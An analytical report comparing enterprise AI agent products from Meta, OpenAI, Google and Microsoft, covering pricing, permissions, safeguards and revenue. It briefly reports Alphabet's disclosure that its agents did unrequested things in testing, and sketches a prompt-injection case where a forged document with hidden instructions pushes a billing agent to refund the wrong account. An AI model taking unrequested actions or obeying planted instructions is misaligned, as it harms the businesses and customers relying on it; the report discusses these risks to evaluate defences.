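In Meta's advertising auction, each advertiser bids for an outcome it wants, such as a booking. Meta estimates how likely a given person is to produce that outcome and multiplies the likelihood by the bid. It also takes the ad's quality into account. If a hotel bids $20 for a booking and the person has a 1% chance of making one, showing the hotel's ad is worth 20 cents to Meta. If a restaurant bids $5 and the same person has a 6% chance of booking a table, its ad is worth 30 cents, so the restaurant gets the space.

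The same arithmetic applies to an agent's time. A car rental company might pay $10 a booking and get one booking from every 20 conversations, making each conversation worth 50 cents to Meta. A florist might pay $2 an order and get one order from every ten conversations, making each worth 20 cents. When computing power is short, Meta earns more by serving the rental company first. Businesses also benefit, because they don't pay for an agent that sells nothing.

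The comparison fails when a business loses the auction. Meta can replace a losing advertisement with another one without anyone noticing, but a customer who messages the florist on WhatsApp about tulips still expects a reply if the florist loses. Meta could answer her more slowly or with a cheaper model, but it can't very well ignore her. Zuckerberg did not explain on the call how the auction would handle this.

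Attribution is a harder problem, because people who message a car rental company usually want a car already and may have booked without the agent. Suppose 100 people write in, and 36 book through the agent when 30 would have booked through the old service. At $5 a booking, Meta charges $180 for all 36. The agent added only six bookings, so the company paid $30 for each extra one. If it earns $25 from a booking, it loses money on the agent even though the fee is only $5.

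Movida's figures don't show which kind of case it is, because a returning customer who books in three messages is the kind who might have booked anyway.

A control group would help here as well, and advertisers already run such experiments. A business could keep a random tenth of its customers away from the agent and pay only for the difference in sales. But most of the businesses Meta serves are small and have too few customers for the difference to be clear. They would probably have to accept Meta's count, as they largely do with advertisements. Customer service is even harder to measure because there is no sale to count. A fee for each "resolved" complaint would give Meta a reason to count a complaint as resolved when the customer had only stopped replying.

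### The Muse agent's first six weeks

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent by the third-quarter call on 21 October, six weeks after its launch, and about 25% of them were using it on any given day, according to Estrada (2026) in *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind*. The agent, which can spend its users' money, therefore had roughly 2.5 million users a day.

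Shopping is the agent's most common use. In its report on the call, *Meta财报带来惊喜* (2026), the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社) adds that more than a quarter of users had bought something, with an average purchase of over $200. Even at one purchase each, that comes to more than $500 million of goods in six weeks. Zuckerberg also said that early users were more likely to stay the longer they had used the agent, which is true of most products because the people who dislike them leave first.

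For now the shopping relies on Stripe, a payments company. More than a million businesses accept Link, Stripe's digital wallet, where the agent pays with the user's saved payment method. For other shops, Link issues a single-use card number for the approved purchase. Stripe says that the user must approve the total in the chat each time and that the agent never sees the underlying payment details.

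Meta plans to charge the seller a fee when the agent completes a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Consumers would pay only for heavier use or better models. At a hypothetical fee of 2%, those first $500 million of purchases would have brought in $10 million, compared with the $63.1 billion Meta earned from advertising in the third quarter. The agent is also expensive to run. Zuckerberg expects its computing to become ten times more cost-efficient within a year, and high profits to follow within a few years if the improvement continues.

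Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, that would let a consumer's agent communicate securely with a company's agent instead of clicking through the company's website. Li admitted that adoption "will likely be uneven", because companies worry about losing their direct relationship with customers.

Businesses might also worry about how Meta would bill them. Suppose a customer sees a shop's advertisement on Instagram and asks her Muse agent to buy the product, and her agent negotiates the purchase with the shop's Business Agent. Meta could then charge the shop for the advertisement, the Business Agent's work and the completed purchase. Each may have helped, but Meta itself would be measuring how much each contributed.

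### Large companies come last

On the July call, six weeks before the Muse agent came out, Zuckerberg said that agents in general still took "a bunch of fiddling" and might seem magical at first but then break down over time. He thought coding agents had succeeded first partly because programmers were willing to put in the work.

Meta then released several products in two months. Two weeks after Muse Code, it released a Mac app for influencers and small businesses, described in Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). The app can read a company's email, calendars and documents in Google Workspace, and show which of its advertisements are working. The Muse agent followed in September. On 29 September, the day after announcing its enterprise unit, Meta launched Muse for Small Business. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) describes it as an agent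 that works in the background towards the business's goals. Holloway (2026), in *Meta Expands Muse AI Agent to Target Small Businesses*, reported that it connects to Shopify, Stripe and the workplace chat service Slack, and has new safeguards on spending.

These releases fit the order of customers that Zuckerberg set out in October. 财联社 reported that Meta's enterprise business is concentrating for now on charging developers for its models and Muse Code. Its long-term aim is a business network of Muse agents, which Meta would build first for small and medium-sized businesses before offering a version of the agent that fits inside a large company's systems. Li's remarks on the same call suggest the last step is some way off. She expected the enterprise opportunity "to develop over multiple years", Estrada reported, and said Meta would increase its investment as customers proved their demand.

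The order makes sense given Meta's strengths. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that business agents were a natural extension of selling to advertisers, whereas selling coding and productivity tools was "a somewhat different muscle". A shop owner can also use something close to the consumer product, because she is the user, the employer and the buyer.

The consumer agent's safety system assumes that the person who requests an action can also approve it. Axios reported that a component called Sentinel reviews each action the agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can give the agent read-only access to a service, and can limit permission to one task or a set period. These controls are a sound basis for a work version, but in a large company's finance department, the employee who requests a payment must not be the one who approves it. Sentinel would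 have to send the request to the right manager, and would need a rule for when that manager is away.

Privacy would need more rethinking. Consumers can opt out of having Meta train its models on their conversations, but corporate buyers would expect to be excluded by default. The planned Muse Confidential VM would encrypt a user's data with a key that only the user holds, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout* (2026). That is excellent for someone's medical records, but an employer could not accept it. When an employee resigned, the company would lose access to the work her agent had been doing, and it could not hand over the records if a court asked for them. A work version would have to let the company hold the key without giving Meta access to the data.

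## OpenAI's Frontier platform

Frontier is OpenAI's agent platform for employers, who need to decide what each agent may see and do and to check its work afterwards. Agent platforms are the layer where Meta offers the least. OpenAI launched Frontier to a limited set of customers on 5 February 2026 and said more would get access over the next few months (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) noted that rivals were gaining ground with business customers at the time.

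OpenAI argues that models can already do much more than companies manage to use them for. This is partly because each new agent can access only a few of a company's systems. An agent that can read the support team's messages but not the payment records can't check whether a customer has paid.

### Following a billing dispute

OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a customer's problem from start to finish. It looks up the customer's records, checks company policy, files the update and involves a person only when necessary. To see what each part of the platform contributes, suppose a phone company charges a customer $60 twice for June, and she writes to ask for one payment back.

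To find out what happened, the agent first needs her account details, both invoices, the payment records and the refund policy, which may be in four different systems. Frontier's Business Context connects these systems and gives every agent the same information about how the company works, which has to include what the records mean. If one system files a charge under the month of the calls and another under the month of the invoice, two legitimate charges can look like a duplicate. A company that bought only model access would itself have to build a connection to each system and explain these differences to the agent.

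Next, the agent has to act. A model alone can only write that the customer should get $60 back. Other software has to send the refund to the billing system, return the result to the model and try again if the system was down. Frontier's Agent Execution does this, and lets agents work with files, run code and use other programs on the company's own computers, in its cloud or on OpenAI's servers. Agents also keep memories of past work. OpenAI told VentureBeat that Frontier would not replace its developer tools, so companies that prefer to build this part themselves still can (*OpenAI launches centralized agent platform*).

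The phone company will also want to limit what the agent can do. In Frontier, each agent has its own identity and permissions, much like an employee's account. The billing agent might be able to read invoices and issue refunds but not change anyone's bank details. If it used an employee's login instead, it would have all her permissions, and her name would appear on every refund. Frontier also logs what agents do, so an auditor can trace the $60 later. If the company bought only model access, it would have to set up the accounts, permissions and logs itself.

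Finally, somebody has to check whether the agent makes good decisions. Frontier evaluates agents' work and feeds the results back to them. *Management for Agents* infers from OpenAI's promotional images that a company can score an agent against known correct answers or have another model judge qualities such as politeness. An agent that grants every refund will be quick, polite and popular, but if it handles 5,000 disputes a month and wrongly refunds $60 in 4% of them, it gives away $12,000 a month. Only a comparison with correct decisions will reveal that loss. A company without the platform would have to collect old disputes with known answers and rerun the tests whenever it changed models.

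On 22 July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a separate product for almost exactly this job. It provides voice and chat agents for work such as customer support. In OpenAI's billing example, the agent also verifies the customer's identity before accessing her account. A company can test the agent on simulated conversations before launching it. Once the agent is in use, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, analyzes the conversations that went badly and proposes changes, which staff test and approve.

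OpenAI's announcement and help page for Presence don't connect it to Frontier, so how the two relate is unclear. The help page does distinguish Presence from ChatGPT Workspace Agents, which employees create inside ChatGPT and Slack. The phone company would need to ask OpenAI's sales team which of these products to buy.

### Agents from other vendors

Frontier can manage agents that a company built itself, bought from OpenAI or bought from another vendor. According to *Management for Agents*, administrators can import agents that use any model. This is useful because large companies rarely buy all their software from one vendor.

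OpenAI also recruited six AI companies to build products that work closely with Frontier. They include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Sierra and Decagon, which make customer service agents. Since July, OpenAI has competed with Sierra and Decagon through Presence. Customers who want a neutral platform to manage their agents might reasonably worry that OpenAI would rather sell them its own.

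It is also unclear how much of an imported agent's work Frontier can monitor. If the agent runs on its maker's servers, Frontier may record that the agent issued a refund but not how it reached that decision.

### Engineers, consultants and unpublished prices

Along with its software, OpenAI provides forward-deployed engineers who work inside a customer's organisation to get agents into use. In May it created a separate business for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and owns jointly with investment firms and consultancies (OpenAI, 2026). The new company had more than $4 billion to spend and gained about 150 engineers and deployment specialists by buying the consulting firm Tomoro. A second purchase, Northslope, brought its total to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

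A typical project begins with a study of where AI would help most. The customer's managers then choose a few processes, and the engineers build and test agents for them. Because this takes time, the number of engineers limits how many customers OpenAI can serve. If 300 engineers worked in teams of four and each project took six months, they could complete 150 projects a year. OpenAI lists "available delivery capacity" among the factors that determine whether a customer gets access to Presence.

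OpenAI added to that capacity in February by signing multi-year agreements with four consulting firms: Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. BCG and McKinsey help executives decide how to reorganise work around agents, while Accenture and Capgemini also connect Frontier to the customer's systems. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told CNBC that it chose consultancies for their existing relationships with large companies, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies*. The technology news site DIGIT pointed out that all four firms had already made deals with OpenAI's rivals.

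OpenAI's product page for Frontier showed no price on 19 November, more than nine months after the launch. OpenAI sets the price of Presence separately for each customer. A buyer therefore has to talk to OpenAI's sales staff before comparing either product's price with Meta Business Agent's, which is public. The engineers' time could also be a large part of the bill, especially for a company with old or badly documented systems.

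### Customers and their results

The first companies to adopt Frontier included HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber. The Spanish bank BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile had tried the approach before launch. HP has since shown the clearest commitment. In June it was extending Frontier to customer service, software development and internal operations, according to *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations* (Abdullahi, 2026).

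OpenAI does not name the customers behind its most impressive results. In its launch post, it wrote that agents had cut a manufacturer's production planning from six weeks to one day and helped an energy producer raise output by up to 5%, worth more than $1 billion in revenue. In another case, agents found the cause of failed hardware tests in minutes instead of about four hours. The first two examples come from OpenAI's work with businesses over several years, so they are evidence for its models and engineers but not specifically for Frontier, which launched the day of the post.

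OpenAI reports a more specific result for Presence from its own English-language phone line, where the agent resolves 75% of callers' problems without help from staff. That is lower than the 85% Meta reported for Movida on WhatsApp, but the two results can't be ranked because phone callers may have harder problems than people renting cars, and each company is reporting on its own product. The outside companies OpenAI named in July were still at an early stage, with BBVA and the insurer IAG exploring uses for Presence and SoftBank testing it in Japanese.

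Some of these customers have a financial interest in OpenAI's success. BBVA and SoftBank Corp. are founding partners of the Deployment Company. McKinsey and Capgemini, which advise companies on whether and how to adopt Frontier, are also investors in the Deployment Company. They may well believe in the product, but an endorsement from a company without such an interest would be stronger evidence.

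### OpenAI's enterprise revenue

OpenAI's total revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter and almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). On 10 November, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that enterprise revenue had doubled in a quarter and now made up half of the total (first reported by The Wall Street Journal; also in 杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). In January she had put the enterprise share at about 40% and expected it to approach half by the end of the year.

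Friar's figures are consistent. Enterprise revenue was half of the $10 billion total, or $5 billion, which implies $2.5 billion in the second quarter. She said consumer sales had grown 20%, so they would have risen from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion. The second-quarter total would then be about $6.7 billion, and growth from there to $10 billion is just under 50%.

Estimates of OpenAI's annual revenue pace differ. Friar put it at about $50 billion. Six weeks earlier, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, had cited unnamed sources who said that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would have earned about $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August combined. Average monthly revenue in July and August would then have been slightly lower than in the second quarter, which is hard to believe of a company growing this fast. The higher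 figure may include contracts that customers had signed but not yet paid for.

Growth may have stalled since. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months before, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections. The article names no source, so it deserves less weight than Friar's statement. Customers seem to be using the models more. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users were sending three times as many requests to large reasoning models as seven months earlier. But OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively, so revenue from those requests may not have tripled.

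None of these figures shows how much Frontier earns. OpenAI's enterprise revenue also includes sales of ChatGPT to employers and model access for developers. Friar credited the growth to coding and cybersecurity products and to Dots, an assistant OpenAI is bringing into companies. She did not mention Frontier in the remarks 杨 quotes. The more than one million business customers OpenAI claims include every business that has adopted any of its products or APIs over several years.

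OpenAI is also still losing money. Its adjusted losses widened in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

### Limits and criticisms

Analysts disagreed about how new Frontier was. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* called it "yet another agent builder and control tower tool", but considered it critical for OpenAI, which needs to sell more than models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Frontier* asked whether the platform would reduce the complexity of using agents or only move it to a new layer. Futurum's worry seems justified for a company with three agents, because connecting every system to Frontier could be more work than managing the agents separately, but a company with 300 agents has much more to gain.

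Outsiders also had little to examine. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with major consulting firms to push Frontier agent platform* noted in February that details were scarce. The November product page describes the platform's parts but has no technical documentation that buyers could use to check OpenAI's descriptions before meeting its sales team.

A more lasting concern is dependence on OpenAI. Frontier's agents can operate programs such as Salesforce and Workday, and Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*, raised the possibility that Frontier might eventually replace them. Even if it doesn't, employees who use those programs through agents will come to rely on Frontier. OpenAI says the platform uses open standards and works with the data, applications and agents a company already has. That makes it easier to start using Frontier but not necessarily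 to leave. After two years, the phone company's most valuable assets on the platform would be its agents' memories, its tests and its explanations of how its records fit together. OpenAI did not say in its launch post whether a customer could take these to a competitor.

Security is harder when an agent can reach many systems. A fraudster could send the phone company a document with hidden instructions to refund someone else's account. Narrow permissions would limit the damage, but they can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs for its job. OpenAI points to its access controls, logs and alignment with recognised security standards. These include SOC 2 Type II, under which an outside auditor checks whether a supplier's security controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit is good evidence of how carefully OpenAI guards its systems, but much weaker evidence of whether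 a customer's agent will reject a forged invoice.

### What Meta can match

Meta has announced equivalents for several parts of Frontier, mostly for agents that talk to a company's customers.

| Part of Frontier | What Meta has announced |
|---|---|
| Connections to a company's data and software | Meta Business Agent Platform; a smaller set of connections in Muse for Small Business |
| A place for agents to run | Hosting for Meta Business Agent; a separate virtual machine for each Muse agent |
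| Evaluation | Tests of Meta Business Agent before and after it goes live |
| Forward-deployed engineers | Planned, at first for business agents |
| Shared business context for agents in every department | No equivalent |
| An identity for each agent, with permissions set by the employer | No equivalent |
| Management of other vendors' agents | No equivalent |

The phone company could already use Meta Business Agent to settle the disputed $60 on WhatsApp if its developers connected the agent to the billing system. Its finance department might also want another agent to check the month's refunds against the bank statements, but Meta hasn't announced a product that would let the company give that agent its own permissions and supervise both agents. Meta's planned Personal Agent Protocol wouldn't help, because it connects consumers' agents to companies' agents.

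## Google's and Microsoft's enterprise offerings

Microsoft and Google now sell agents that work inside their own email and spreadsheet software. They already store their customers' documents, manage their employee accounts and have contracts with them. A finance department that wants an agent to check refunds against bank statements probably uses one company's software already. OpenAI has to connect Frontier to Microsoft's and Google's systems from outside, and Meta would have to do the same.

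| What the customer needs | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that searches company information | Gemini Enterprise | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| AI inside email, documents and spreadsheets | Gemini in Workspace | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Tools for building agents | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Copilot Studio, Foundry |
| Supervision of agents | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Agent 365 |
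| Rented computing power | Google Cloud Platform | Azure |

### Gemini at work

Gemini is Google's family of AI models. Employees use Gemini Enterprise to run agents and to ask questions about information in their company's files and applications, including other vendors' applications. Google launched it in October 2025 at $30 per employee a month for large organisations, although big customers usually negotiate their own prices.

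In January 2025 Google began including Gemini features in the business plans for Workspace, its package of Gmail, Docs, Sheets and other office software, instead of selling them as an add-on. Employees of a Workspace customer can therefore have Gemini summarise a long email thread even if their company never decided to buy AI.

Suppose a support manager at the phone company asks an assistant why the limit on refunds changed in June. The answer wasn't in the model's training data, so search software has to find the relevant documents and pass them to the model with her question. The software usually keeps an index of the company's files and a record of who may open each one. Because the manager has signed in with her work account, the software can check which files she may open. It might find the refund policy, open to all staff; a memo restricted to the finance department; and a personnel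 file on someone who abused the old limit. The software drops the memo and the personnel file, and the model answers from the policy alone. The software has to filter the documents before passing them to the model, because a model instructed to keep two of them secret might still reveal them.

This method works only if the underlying permissions are correct. Someone may have shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company years ago without anyone noticing, and an assistant can find it in seconds without breaking any rules. Many companies therefore have to clean up years of careless sharing before they turn on an assistant from either Google or Microsoft. Permissions in the index can also be out of date. If the software copies them once a night, an employee who leaves a project in the morning can still search its files for the rest of the day.

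Agents need tighter limits because they can change things as well as find them. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, warns in its latest quarterly filing that agents it built have sometimes done things in testing that nobody asked for. Many risks listed in such filings are hypothetical, but Alphabet has already observed this behavior.

Google sells the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform to companies that want to build their own agents. The launch presentations, summarised in Stock Analysis' *Alphabet Earnings Call Transcripts*, covered building agents from reusable skills, giving them shared context and governing them from one place. The platform therefore competes directly with OpenAI's Frontier.

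Google also has more ways to earn money from an agent than OpenAI does. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told analysts in October that a customer who builds an agent also buys computing power for its tasks, storage for its memories and a database for its context (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Google could therefore discount the model and still earn money from these other services. Meta has no cloud business to offset such a discount.

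### What Google Cloud's growth includes

Google Cloud's revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% from $15.2 billion a year earlier. Its operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion. Revenue had grown 82% in the second quarter, according to the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

These figures cover far more than enterprise AI. They include ordinary cloud computing, Workspace and a newer business selling complete systems built around TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google used to offer TPUs only in its own data centres but now also puts them in customers' buildings and supplies them to other cloud providers. Kurian called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to growth. He said growth without them was also very strong but gave no figure, so it is unclear how much of the doubling came from companies using Gemini and how much from AI laboratories buying hardware.

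The order backlog, or contracted revenue that Google has yet to earn, is similarly mixed. Google Cloud's backlog was $514 billion in July, according to *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call*. Rijo reports that Alphabet's total backlog was $567.7 billion at the end of September, including a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. The two totals may not cover the same contracts, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to new cloud orders.

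Google gives no seat count for Gemini Enterprise. It says nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use the product, the same figure it gave in July. That figure is a poor measure of adoption because a company counts as a user whether it has 50 people testing the product or 50,000 relying on it.

Token counts give a better idea of volume. More than 2,600 customers used at least 100 billion tokens over the past 12 months, and about 75 used at least 10 trillion. At a company with 50,000 employees, 100 billion tokens comes to about 2 million per employee a year, or fewer than 10,000 per working day. A single question can use that many if the assistant has to read several documents, so a large company could pass this threshold with fairly light use. At the same company, 10 trillion tokens would be close to a million per employee per working day. Employees don't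 type that much, so most of that use must come from software and agents.

Kurian also said that customers who used Gemini Enterprise in the third quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending in a year. Google only began using that name for the product in October 2025, so the comparison must include customers of an earlier product. It's a good sign that they stayed and spent more, but many were probably running small trials a year ago, and expanding a trial into a full deployment can easily quadruple its cost.

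Even this much cloud revenue has not covered Alphabet's spending on data centres and chips. Google Cloud's operating margin widened to 36.2%, but Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative $9.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Meta hopes enterprise sales will help pay for similar spending, but it is starting with a far smaller business.

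### Microsoft's Copilot, Copilot Studio and Foundry

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It finds company documents in much the same way as the phone company's assistant, but Microsoft already runs the systems that hold the files, emails, meeting records and permissions. A Microsoft service called Work IQ gives agents access to this information.

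In *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described Copilot's biggest update so far. It combines chat, coding, Cowork (a tool for multi-step tasks) and Autopilots (long-running agents).

A company can also build its own agents. Copilot Studio lets employees describe what an agent should do and choose its sources without writing much code. Foundry is for developers, and provides models, memory, tests and closed environments where agents can run safely. Foundry had more than 120,000 customers in October, up from 100,000 in July, and its revenue had more than tripled in a year. Nadella said Unilever uses the platform to automate order-taking and handle disputes over trade discounts, while Rolls-Royce uses it to manage maintenance for jet engines with 30,000 parts. Both uses resemble the phone company's back-office work more than anything Meta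 has announced.

Microsoft also provides engineers. In July it launched Microsoft Frontier Co., which is unrelated to OpenAI's Frontier. Microsoft (2026) plans to place 6,000 engineers and industry specialists with customers, compared with the hundreds at OpenAI's Deployment Company. Before the launch, it tested the idea for a year, completing more than 330 projects for 164 customers.

### How an agent inherits an employee's rules

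Most companies that use Microsoft 365 keep their staff accounts in Entra, Microsoft's directory of who works at a company and what each person may open. In May, Microsoft launched Agent 365, which extends its existing identity, security and management systems to AI agents.

At the phone company, the finance staff might already belong to a group that can open bank statements, and a rule might stop anyone from emailing those statements outside the company. An administrator could give the refund-checking agent its own account with read-only access to the statements and apply the same email rule to it. She wouldn't have to explain the finance department's rules again to a new supplier, and she could close the account once the agent was no longer needed, as she would for an employee who resigned.

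An agent that inherits all of an employee's permissions can also have too much access. On the October call, Nadella described Microsoft's approach as separating "intelligence from authority", meaning that software outside the model enforces the limits. A new security product, Perception, is meant to limit an agent's permissions to what each task requires and to have other agents watch for unsafe actions. It was still in preview with selected customers in October.

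Microsoft applies the same idea to Dynamics 365, its software for sales, finance and customer service. Agents can use MCP to take more than 650,000 kinds of action there, under the same permissions and audit trails as a human user. Meta's Business Agent Platform does not yet support MCP.

Customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by October, up from nearly 40 million in July. Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, had audited 7.6 billion agent activities in total, or about 150 per registered agent. Customers may not audit everything, so the true average is probably higher, but many of the registered agents must do very little.

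### Seats, bundles and credits

Microsoft launched Microsoft 365 Copilot in November 2023 at $30 per employee a month, on top of the price of its office software. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent research firm, noted in October 2025 that Microsoft still hadn't disclosed how many seats it had sold. Three months later, Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3.3% of the more than 450 million paid business seats for Microsoft 365, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats*.

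By July, Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 had 470 million in October, which puts Copilot's share at roughly 6.4% on the July count. Microsoft gave no newer Copilot count in October, so the current share is probably higher. At the launch price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. Actual revenue is likely lower because large customers negotiate discounts.

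Microsoft also sells Copilot in a larger bundle, E7, with Agent 365, Entra's security products and E5, the most complete of its older office packages. Thousands of customers had bought E7 by October, for what Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, called "millions of paid seats". The largest sale announced in July was to the accounting firm EY, for 400,000 employees.

Charging only per user is risky if agents let companies employ fewer people, so Microsoft is adding usage charges. Customers pay a subscription for everyday work and buy credits when agents do more. The number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the third quarter. Hood expects office workers to adopt this kind of pricing more slowly than programmers have, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

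On 1 December, Microsoft was due to switch on usage-based billing by default for Copilot Business, the version of Copilot for companies with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user a month, which a company's reseller can change, including to zero. In 2025, Microsoft charged one cent for a credit bought as needed. At that price, the limit would allow extra monthly charges of $40 per user, or $12,000 for a company with 300 seats.

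All of this is part of a much larger business. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports Microsoft Cloud revenue of $63.9 billion for the quarter to September, up 30%. That includes Azure, Microsoft 365 and parts of LinkedIn. Azure alone grew 48%. Redmond cites a TechCrunch figure of $33.2 billion for Azure but could not find a Microsoft statement confirming it. If it is right, Azure's revenue is slightly higher than Google Cloud's, even though Google's figure includes Workspace.

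### Models from several laboratories

Foundry offers more than 11,000 models, including Microsoft's own MAI family and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. The clothing company Levi Strauss, for example, uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic to run more than 1,000 specialised agents. Microsoft says the number of customers building agents with several models grew fivefold in a year.

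Microsoft usually chooses which model handles a Copilot query. About 90% of queries use "auto mode", which sends each task to a model based on quality, speed and cost. An employee who asks for a meeting summary and then a complicated financial analysis may use two companies' models without knowing it.

*Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) quotes Nadella's view that models are only "an input". This view suits Microsoft, which owns the software around the models, but it has some merit because Microsoft can send work elsewhere if one supplier raises its prices or has an outage. Microsoft's own models are also getting better at routine tasks. The company says MAI-Code-1-Flash matches GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at a much lower cost, and it aims to match leading models within three to six months of their release.

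That works against Zuckerberg's hope of earning a premium from Meta's models. Muse Ember is cheap and capable, so it might suit automatic selection very well, but Microsoft would have to add it first. Microsoft already has cheap models of its own, for which it pays no other laboratory.

Nadella also predicted that customers would prefer vendors that can prove they don't use company knowledge for their own benefit. Meta's contributor tier, which offers a discount for sharing data, is a poor fit for those customers.

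### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invests in OpenAI, sells its models, supplies its computing power and competes with it for corporate customers. The two companies revised their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft received extended rights to OpenAI's intellectual property along with new exclusivity terms, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q1 FY 2026*. The companies may have changed these terms since.

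Microsoft's commercial backlog was $678 billion in June, up 84% in a year, but excluding OpenAI it had grown only 25%. Those percentages imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $217 billion, about a third of the total. The backlog was almost unchanged in September, at $677 billion.

On the October call, Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs put OpenAI at 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter. If she meant total revenue, that's about $10 billion, roughly as much as OpenAI took in from all its customers that quarter. OpenAI can keep spending at that rate only while investors fund it.

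Nadella told analysts that relying on four customers who buy a lot of capacity was not a business in his view, and that he wanted many customers instead. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than the companies that build frontier models. But its future orders depend much more heavily on one of those companies, which makes his remark a little awkward.

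Microsoft has reduced its dependence on OpenAI's technology more than its dependence on OpenAI's money. It develops MAI models and has invested in Anthropic, recording a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the quarter to June.

### The incumbent's advantage

An incumbent is a supplier that a customer already uses. If the phone company has 10,000 employees on Microsoft 365, it can add Copilot to its existing contract, under legal terms it has already agreed to and security reviews it has already completed. Its documents are in Microsoft's storage, and its administrators can give employees access from a console they use every day. To use a rival's assistant instead, the company would have to approve another supplier, connect the assistant to its documents and make sure it enforced the existing permissions.

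Bundling makes it even harder for a rival to compete with Copilot. If a company pays $60 per employee a month for its office and security software, and Copilot costs $30 separately but a bundle of both costs $80, then Copilot effectively costs $20. A rival that charges $25 is cheaper than Copilot on its own but more expensive than Copilot in the bundle. Once the company has signed for the bundle, it saves nothing by turning Copilot off before the contract ends, so the rival's product has to be worth at least $25 more per employee each month than Copilot to justify buying it.

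Google has the same advantage with companies that use Workspace, and they don't have to choose a bundle because the Workspace price includes Gemini features. Meta's nearest equivalent is on WhatsApp, where it controls the app and the charge for delivering messages. That helps Meta sell Meta Business Agent to a shop, but does little to help it sell a bank an assistant for its lawyers.

These advantages do not appear to have been decisive. More than two and a half years after Copilot's launch, over 90% of Microsoft 365 seats still had no paid Copilot seat. Companies had either decided that Copilot wasn't worth the extra cost for most employees or had not yet made a decision.

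Copilot sales have sped up recently. Microsoft took more than two years to sell the first 15 million seats and about six months to sell the next 15 million. But bundling can raise the number of seats more than it raises demand. A company that buys E7 mainly for its security products also gets Copilot for every employee the deal covers, including those who never use it.

Paid seats can also far outnumber active users in large deployments, because it takes time to train staff and check what they can access. In July, NHS England was still rolling Copilot out to 505,000 staff, and HSBC had committed to 200,000 seats. In October, Volkswagen announced plans to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees.

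In response to doubts about use, Microsoft says customers now reach "high usage" within days, when it used to take months. Microsoft defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a given month, which is a low bar. A customer paying $30 a month for each of 1,000 seats would qualify if 810 people each asked Copilot one question a month and the rest asked none. It would be paying about $37 per question.

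Daily use of Copilot would be a stronger measure. Microsoft says it has risen more than fivefold in a year and nearly 50% in the latest quarter, which is hard to explain by bundling alone. But Microsoft didn't give the number of daily users, and it hadn't disclosed how many seats it had a year earlier, so the share of paying customers' employees who use Copilot every day is unknown.

Microsoft also says a trial at NHS England saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day, which would easily justify $30 a month if it held up across the whole workforce. Nadella did not say how the time was measured. Employees who estimate their own savings may overstate them, and time saved on email doesn't necessarily become time spent with patients.

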